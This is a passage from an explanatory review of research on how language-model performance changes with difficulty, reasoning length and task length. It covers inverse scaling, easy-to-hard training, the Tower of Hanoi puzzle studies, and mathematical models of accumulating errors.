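Two other types of task gave more mixed results. When models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to give less weight to hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more weight to sleep and stress. Several other models showed no clear trend, and giving models a few solved examples largely fixed the problem. On logic puzzles, longer answers tended to be less accurate when the model chose the length, but asking for more reasoning sometimes helped.

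The researchers also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. o3 became more accurate when irrelevant statements were added, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. A person would probably have ranked the difficulty of these questions in the wrong order.

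These are artificial tasks, and the models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. Most of the safety questions also showed no clear trend. Still, an evaluator who tests a model only with short reasoning can't assume that it will behave at least as well when it reasons for longer. Gema and colleagues recommend testing over the full range of reasoning lengths.

### Large models that write too much

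Inverse scaling also occurs on parts of ordinary tests. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), the small models outscored the large ones by an average of 28 points. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they wrote too much.

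To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without a limit on answer length (50 words for mathematics, 10 for reading comprehension). The limit raised the large models' accuracy from about 40% to 67% and lowered the small models' from 84% to 81%, so the gap shrank from 44 points to 15. On problems from GSM8K and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, the large models overtook the small ones. The limit did not help on BoolQ, which requires models to combine information from a passage.

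The experiment shows that prompting matters, but it probably exaggerates how much brevity helps. Hakim chose these problems because large models had done badly on them with the original prompt. Some of those failures will have been due to bad luck or a poor match between model and prompt, so almost any new prompt would probably have raised the scores. A fairer test would also apply the length limit to problems on which large models had done well, and compare it with another change of wording. The two reversals are especially uncertain because they rest on only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim's claim that they prove large models have superior hidden abilities is therefore too strong.

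### Images and step-by-step reasoning

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in models that answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on eight standard benchmarks, comparing every pair of models within a family on each category of question, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right, which happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%).

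Some of the gaps were large. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion, which uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, scored 60%. In another family, a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter one by 79% to 59%. Many of the other cases could be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant by the usual standard, even before correcting for the very large number of comparisons. The models in a family also differ in ways other than size, such as their training data.

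The researchers then asked the models to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead in the 375 cases fell from eight questions to zero, but in 96 cases it still led by at least five. Part of the fall came from smaller models getting worse. Part may also have come from selection, because leads that researchers select for being large tend to shrink on any retest, as in Hakim's experiment. For that reason, the 96 cases in which a large lead remained are better evidence of inverse scaling than the original 375.

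The most useful result for forecasting is that comparing models across a family's full range of sizes rarely shows the wrong trend on a narrow skill, while comparing two neighbouring sizes easily can. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and category, accuracy rose and fell as models grew instead of falling steadily. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons.

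### Strong models that fail easy questions

People who use AI systems often reason in the opposite direction, assuming that a system that can solve a hard problem can be trusted with easy ones. The Rasch model implies this too. A system that gets half the questions right at one level of difficulty should get 95% right three units below it, and over 99% five units below.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They measured difficulty by asking people how likely an average person was to fail. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so these human judgements predicted success fairly well. They did better than most of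 the human measures Kordi and colleagues tested, perhaps because the questions in each of Zhou's sets covered such a wide range.

But the models were not reliable even on the easiest questions. The one clear exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and not clearly on easy ones. Every LLaMA model got fewer than 60% of the easiest questions right, after correcting for guessing on the science questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have favoured difficult training examples over simple ones because they want high overall scores.

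The newer models also gave wrong answers in many cases where older ones had given no usable answer, and people who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones. A user can't rely on a model's successes at hard problems to decide which answers need checking. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities could also underestimate a model by treating a few failures on easy questions as good evidence that it lacks a harder ability, when it may still succeed on harder questions. The same mistake is possible with software tasks, where models sometimes fail at jobs that take people only minutes.

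### What later models show

Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models that use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed in similar ways. Because the examples were hand-picked, they do not show how often the newer models fail.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models that follow an instruction still do so after small changes to its wording or details. The most reliable model, GPT-5, did 18.3% worse on the changed instructions. Reasoning models and more recent models were generally more reliable. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 71 on the paper's measure of reliability, compared with 57 for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. But a higher score on the original instructions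 did not always mean greater reliability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored lower than the 32-billion-parameter version on the original instructions but higher on the reliability measure.

Gema and colleagues found little sign that longer reasoning lowers scores on the contest's tasks. They take this to suggest that larger model size and longer reasoning lead to different kinds of failure. They had to look beyond the existing tests and write most of the questions themselves to find tasks on which longer reasoning lowered scores.

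## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Developers usually train a model to answer hard questions by using similar questions with known answers. Those answers become more expensive and less reliable as the questions get harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) points out that even people who have physics PhDs, or are studying for them, can get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. If training on easy questions also improved results on hard ones, developers could make models better at tasks where people cannot reliably supply the answers. Forecasters could then no longer assume that a shortage of such answers would hold models back.

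### How much easy examples recover

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science from ARC, high-school and college science and mathematics from MMLU, word problems from GSM8K, and yes-or-no trivia from StrategyQA that requires combining several facts. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the right answer. The seven measures agreed only weakly, but models generally did worse on harder questions, whichever measure was used.

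The researchers also tried three kinds of training. The simplest was to put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The others used 160 examples, either to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity or to adjust a small set of added parameters. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided,

share recovered = (E − U)/(H − U).

*E* is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, *H* is the same accuracy after training on hard examples, and *U* is that accuracy with no training. If *U* is 50%, *H* is 60% and *E* is 58%, training on easy examples recovers 80% of the gain from training on hard ones.

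The table shows the main results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and examples in the prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

Only the ARC result is precise. The other intervals are wide partly because there were few hard questions to test on, and partly because the formula divides by the gain from hard examples, which may be small. If hard examples add only 5 points, a 2-point error in *E* changes the share recovered by 40 points. The StrategyQA result is compatible with easy examples providing no benefit.

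The share recovered also fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college-level questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with those from third-grade science. But when the researchers assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the same budget on easy ones usually gave better results on hard questions. Easy examples also did better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones had wrong answers.

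Hase and colleagues think that this training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. Their GSM8K results support this view. Eight solved examples raised Llama 2's accuracy on the whole set from 5% to 56%, and eight examples are too few to teach arithmetic from scratch. But the examples did more than show the model how to format its answers. On MMLU and StrategyQA, the researchers also tried trivially simple examples in the right format, and accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples.

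### A grader trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 12.2% of the hard test problems after training on solutions to easy problems, and 13.0% after training on solutions to hard ones. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the difference is about two problems, which agrees with the result from Hase and colleagues.

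Sun and colleagues then trained a second model on the easy problems to grade solutions, including whether each step was right. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a grader might remain useful on problems too hard for the model it grades. They first used the grader to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Suppose six of ten attempts reach one wrong answer, with an average grade of 0.2, and four reach the right answer, with an average grade of 0.7. A simple vote picks the wrong answer by six to four, but a vote weighted by grade picks the right one by 2.8 to 1.2. With this kind of selection from 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the full test. The advantage of weighted voting over simple voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

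The method also worked on programming problems. A grader trained on introductory problems raised a model's success rate on interview-level ones from 3.3% to 10.7% by picking the best of 16 programs. But a grader can only pick a right answer if at least one attempt is correct, and on many of the hardest mathematics problems, even a large number of attempts produced no right answer.

The researchers also used the grader for reinforcement learning, training models to produce solutions that the grader rates highly. This helped mostly on easy problems. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of seven problems. With better starting data, the model scored 34.0% overall, with 53.8% on easy problems and 16.0% on hard ones.

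### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues suspected that such studies had overestimated how well training carries over, because the studies mostly relied on human judgements of difficulty and split questions into only two or three groups. They collected test results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset from a public leaderboard. The six datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks) and MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. They estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model and sorted each dataset's questions into ten equal bins. Estimates based on a random quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same ranking.

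The mismatch with human measures of difficulty was much worse for some measures and datasets than for others. The table shows some of the correlations, including the highest and lowest in the paper's main text.

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | length of question | 0.42 |
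| MATH | number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | length of answer | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were weaker than 0.3. The near-zero correlation for reasoning steps in MATH may partly reflect the choice of problems, since Kordi and colleagues used only level 5, and correlations tend to shrink when all the questions are similarly hard for people. But some individual questions were also much harder or easier for models than their grade level would suggest. The hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Large Llama and Qwen models got this question wrong. The easiest bin included an eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams.

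The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each trained model on the other nine bins and compared its scores with its scores before training. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro did well on other easy questions, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. Training on the hardest BBH questions lowered scores on the easy ones. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while Llama models mostly did not. On ARC, training on any bin barely changed scores.

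Some of these results are noisy. The bins for ARC, GSM8K and MATH contain only 117 to 132 questions each, so chance alone could typically move a score by about four points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern on MMLU-Pro and BBH, whose bins contain about 1,200 and 525 questions. Training can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When the researchers trained models on MATH's own answers or solutions, every model got worse, so they switched to correct solutions written by the models themselves. Some of the drops below the untrained score on the other datasets could have a similar cause.

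### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of difficulty scale. If a human measure barely tracks difficulty for models, its "easy" and "hard" groups will contain similar mixtures of questions that are easy and hard for models. Training on either group will then have about the same effect, so easy examples will seem to work well on hard questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because models in the earlier studies did worse on the questions that people had rated as hard, and Hase and colleagues found that easy examples also worked well with their model-based measure.

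A wider gap in difficulty explains some of the remaining difference. Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth of a dataset with the hardest tenth, whereas a split into two groups puts many moderately difficult questions in both. The drop from 74% to 57% that Hase and colleagues found with third-grade examples is consistent with this explanation.

The studies also measured success differently. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, 64% after training on hard examples and 63% after training on easy ones. Hase and colleagues would report that easy examples recovered 75% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of three percentage points, which is within the noise for their smaller bins. Small gains may also have been more common in Kordi and colleagues' experiments, because they started with models already trained to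 follow instructions. Hase and colleagues mostly used a model that had only learned to predict text and probably had more to gain from seeing how to answer.

The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on artificial problems of controlled difficulty. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on word problems that combine up to ten quantities. Before training, it solved 2% of problems with 11 quantities and almost none with 16 or more. After reinforcement learning, it solved 93% and 53%, respectively. Reinforcement learning generally helped on harder problems if the model already had some ability at the task, while supervised training sometimes left the model worse than before. Presenting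 the training problems from easiest to hardest made no consistent difference.

These problems were longer but of exactly the same type, so solving them meant applying the same skill more times. That favours easy-to-hard generalization. Exam questions in different difficulty bins, however, may require different knowledge, in which case practising on one bin would help little with another.

### When hard examples work better

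Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion to Sun and colleagues. They defined difficulty by how often a model failed a question before training, then trained models with reinforcement learning on either the hardest or the easiest tenth of the questions. For three models from the Qwen3 and Phi families, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 34 to 39 points after training on the hardest questions and by 3 to 15 points after training on the easiest.

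The explanation lies in the training method, known as GRPO. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from. With *G* independent attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers is 15% for a question the model gets right 98% of the time, 99% for one it gets right half the time, and below 1% for one it gets right once in a thousand attempts. The most useful questions are therefore those the model solves only some of the time.

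Two of their findings fit this account. For the smaller Qwen model, only 4% of training steps on the easiest questions produced mixed results, compared with 34% on the hardest. For a weaker Llama model, the figures were 21% and 55%, so it had more to learn even from its easiest questions. The Llama model's accuracy rose by 37 points after training on the easiest questions and by 40 points after training on the hardest.

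This helps reconcile the results with those of Sun and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.1% of hard problems after reinforcement learning on easy problems alone but 9.2% after the same training on hard problems alone. Their model initially solved only about one hard problem in eight, so it rarely had a success to learn from. "Hard" meant competition mathematics in that study and school word problems in the other. There is also some evidence that training on a mixture of difficulties works best. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned from a stronger model's feedback on their own answers, and those trained only on very easy or very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a range of difficulties.

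Pikus and colleagues also tested whether their training carried over to much harder problems. After training on the hardest GSM8K questions, the smaller Qwen model solved 6 of 15 AIME problems (40.0%) within eight attempts, up from 5 (33.3%). A gain of one problem is very weak evidence that the training carried over.

### The same problem in another notation

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, presented the same underlying problems in ordinary language, as a graph listing which steps must follow which, and as input to a computer program that calculates the answer. In one example, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5. The first two steps can happen at the same time, so the shortest total time is 35 minutes. The researchers trained models on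 one version and tested them on all three.

Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve results on problems in ordinary language, even when models became very good at the format they were trained on. A small Qwen model trained only on graphs tended to add up all the times when a problem was written in words, which would give 45 minutes for the salad. The same was broadly true for larger models, other model families, and problems in mathematics and physics.

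In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen models only on the simpler planning problems. Every training method improved results on more complex problems in the same notation, except the most basic one, which used answers without reasoning. Accuracy still fell as complexity rose, but the skill carried over much better to harder problems than to the same problems in another notation.

Training on graphs did make later training on language more effective, although it did not by itself enable the model to solve problems in words. A small model trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the language problems, compared with 69.8% for one that spent the same number of training steps on language alone.

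This is a problem for any forecast that uses a single scale of difficulty, because all three versions have the same number of steps and the same solution. Evaluators' easy tasks often differ from the real task in form as well as difficulty. For instance, answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods is very different from helping someone carry out an experiment.

### Using this evidence in a forecast

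These studies measured how training changes a model. None of them used a model's score on easy questions to forecast its score on hard ones. They are most directly useful for deciding how to test a model. An evaluator who had tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with 16 or more quantities would have found almost no ability, yet training on shorter problems was enough to raise its score to 53%. Evaluators who worry that a later developer or user could bring out a dangerous ability should therefore train the model on easier examples before testing it on the hard task. They can do this even without solutions to the hard task to train on, provided they can check the model's answers.

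If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or the training may not have brought it out. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of examples might have brought out an ability that supervised training on a narrow set of very easy ones did not. The failure is also weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability if the training examples came in a different form from the hard task.

Difficulty estimated from existing models can help predict which questions will be hard for later models. Kordi and colleagues checked their rankings on two Qwen3 models that they hadn't used to make the estimates, and the models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. But when a task is beyond every current model, forecasters have to rely on human measures of difficulty, which mostly ranked the questions in these datasets poorly.

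All of the tests used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed to mark the responses. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in their original training. If so, training on easy examples may have helped the models recall answers to hard questions that they could not have worked out, and it would help much less with new problems.

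## Puzzles and calculations of growing length

Hard exam questions often require knowledge that easier ones do not. Longer calculations and puzzles mostly require only more repetitions of the same simple steps, so performance on them should be the easiest to forecast.

### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy was close to perfect on the smallest problems and close to zero on the largest, which had up to five digits in each number. A simple extrapolation from the three-digit score would have been too optimistic. The method taught in school requires nine one-digit multiplications for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers. If these steps were independent and the only source of error, GPT-4's 59% would imply 94% accuracy per step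 and a score of 23% on five-digit numbers.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that models match patterns instead of following a general method. To test this, they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications and broke each new problem down into its partial calculations. The partial calculations behind right answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind wrong answers. The trained model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the full working. Training far beyond the point where scores levelled off did not help.

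When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its right answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Those answers can't simply have followed from the steps the model wrote down. Parts of a product are also easy to get without doing the whole calculation. The last digit, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

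A model can therefore do well on short problems with a method that does not extend to long ones. But failure after one training run is weak evidence that a model cannot learn a better method. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes small models that used an external memory to learn Tower of Hanoi puzzles of limited size. Their performance on longer puzzles depended heavily on the random seed.

Reasoning models also do much better on this type of problem. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three of them chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Dziri and colleagues thought models might be unable to master this kind of task. Accuracy followed a smooth curve as the chains grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the errors to small inaccuracies that build up, and note that writing out intermediate steps provably lets a model do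 computations it otherwise could not.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, too, fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

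The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list against the rules. A single illegal move made the whole attempt fail. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for most models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but scored close to zero with eight disks. DeepSeek R1 still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Across the four puzzle types, versions of the same models without extended reasoning did about as well or better on the smallest puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also failed on large ones.

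The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail. They then wrote less, although most were far below their output limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions another interpretation, that the models in some way recognised that they could not finish and reduced their effort. If so, scores on the largest puzzles partly measure the model's effort.

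### Which objections hold

Critics replied within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blames the failures on the requirement to write out every move. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, since a 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. But an eight-disk solution would take only about 2,600 tokens, and models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50. The output limit therefore doesn't explain where the collapse began. In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

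*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The boat held three people, which is too few for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases too. The objection does not affect their main result for this puzzle, because the models mostly failed with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

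That early failure is a problem for any forecast that measures difficulty by length, since Claude could reliably complete 31 moves of Hanoi. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that each Hanoi move is easy to work out, while other puzzles with shorter solutions require more planning. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few river-crossing puzzles in training. They accept that their measure of length is mainly useful for comparing different sizes of the same puzzle.

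The critics also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models succeeded with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, but it is relevant to forecasts of what AI systems can do with tools. It doesn't settle the original question of whether a model can carry out a long series of steps itself, and the program is a textbook example that models have probably seen many times.

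The collapse is sharp partly because each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If the error rate per move were constant, each extra disk would reduce the success rate to slightly less than its square. Under that assumption, DeepSeek R1's 18.2% success rate with eight disks corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. A model with that accuracy would solve 81% of five-disk puzzles, 43% of seven-disk ones and 3% of nine-disk ones. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

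Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the errors, because R1 still failed when they made it always choose the most probable token. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness, whenever the most probable token is wrong.

Claude's results are harder to explain with a constant error rate per move. Even a 90% success rate with five disks would imply 42% with eight, far above Claude's actual score. Claude must therefore have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

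Telling the models how to solve the puzzle did not help either, which Shojaee and colleagues regard as evidence of a deeper weakness. This result would also be expected if the models already knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. The researchers repeated the test on a puzzle about jumping checkers, whose method the models were less likely to have memorised. But the instructions for that puzzle described a search by trial and error, so following them took much more work than producing a fixed list of moves.

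Somewhat later models have also shown sharp drops in performance. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes performance collapsing beyond a certain length in tests of models including Kimi K2 Thinking on nine puzzles. The models it lists are too old to show where the limit is today, and the length that models can manage has varied enormously between systems.

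### The half-life of a chain

Small differences in accuracy per step can explain much of that variation. Setting the chain formula p^n equal to one half, where *p* is the accuracy per step, and taking logarithms gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time,

n = ln(1/2)/ln(p).

For *p* = 99%, the half-life is 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps. It is 693 steps for *p* = 99.9% and 6,931 for *p* = 99.99%. When the error rate is small, the half-life is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

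Tests of single steps can easily miss such improvements. On a test of 100 steps, a model with 99.9% accuracy would get a perfect score 90% of the time, and one with 99.99% accuracy would do so 99% of the time. An evaluator would probably see no difference between them, even though the second model can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it is not.

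### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test the chain model, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words with a number for each. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model tested, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. A forecaster who saw 99% accuracy on the first turn and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error.

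The forecast would fail because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they rewrote the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the length of the conversation stayed the same.

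The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another. Larger models coped better with long conversations but were no less affected by past errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the conversation also helped models that did not reason.

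In another experiment, the researchers gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words at that accuracy. The table shows the results for four reasoning models, with the accuracy per step that the chain formula would imply.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
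|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Because numbers can be added in any order, a model could split this task into smaller sums, so it tests long chains less strictly than Hanoi does. Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

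### Constant failure rates in agents

Ord applied the chain formula to METR's software tasks, counting each minute of human working time as a step and assuming a constant failure rate. Under this assumption, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured figure was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For 99% success, tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter than for 50%. If the task length that agents can manage doubles every seven months, they would reach 99% reliability at a given length roughly four years after first reaching 50%.

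The human professionals in METR's data did not fit this pattern. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, but also noted that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same curve.

When Ord gave up the constant rate in 2026, it was because a more flexible curve fitted the agents better,

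P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

Here *t* is task length and *λ* sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the fitted rate falls with length. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of *k* makes a large difference to forecasts of high reliability. If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of 52 seconds, while a *k* of 0.6 implies 99% success on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's logistic curve gives a third length, which Ord puts at about 20 times the new curve's. Ord concludes that nobody knows how short tasks must be for 99% reliability. METR found that both kinds of curve predict results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well.

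A falling failure rate in the fitted curve may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so Zhao looked at how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a similar two-hour task. If the rate falls as the task goes on, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so succeeding twice at a task should be rarer than succeeding once at a similar task twice as long.

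Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed this. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data, double successes were more common than a constant rate would predict, which suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task. In newer data, the result depended on whether task times came from timing people or from researchers' estimates. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues, which METR's data cannot confirm.

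### When the chain formula fails

The chain formula assumes that errors are independent, and Raju and Netrapalli found that it fitted their results badly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in a model's attention add up over the whole task, and the answer goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. These tasks reuse the same few symbols, so the inaccuracies tend to reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

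Their formula has two constants, a noise rate *r* and the number of ways in which the model might plausibly go wrong. If that number is two, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results very well, though it failed completely in one case.

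The table below compares three curves that pass through 50% at the same length. The second is the one Ord adopted, with a *k* of 0.6, and the third is the formula above.

| Length, relative to the 50% point | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Falling failure rate | 74% | 63% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Accumulating errors | over 99.9% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% |

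The third curve is the most likely to mislead a forecaster who has results only from short tasks, because near-perfect scores on those tasks give almost no sign of the drop on longer ones. It also resembles Claude's results on Hanoi, which were almost perfect at 31 moves and close to zero at 255.

Correcting mistakes has the opposite effect. Dziri and colleagues analyse a chain in which a model on the right track makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability at most *c*. If the chance of recovery is exactly *c*, the probability of being on the right track after many steps approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues expect *c* to be tiny because they have lucky recoveries in mind, but a model that checks its work could do much better. With a 1% chance of error and a 10% chance of recovery at each step, its chance of being on the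 right track would level off at about 91%, however long the task. The chain formula, which leaves out recovery, would give it a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used error correction to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and requested each move separately. Each request contained only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model never had to process a long history. The system requested each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

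If an answer is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers agree, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

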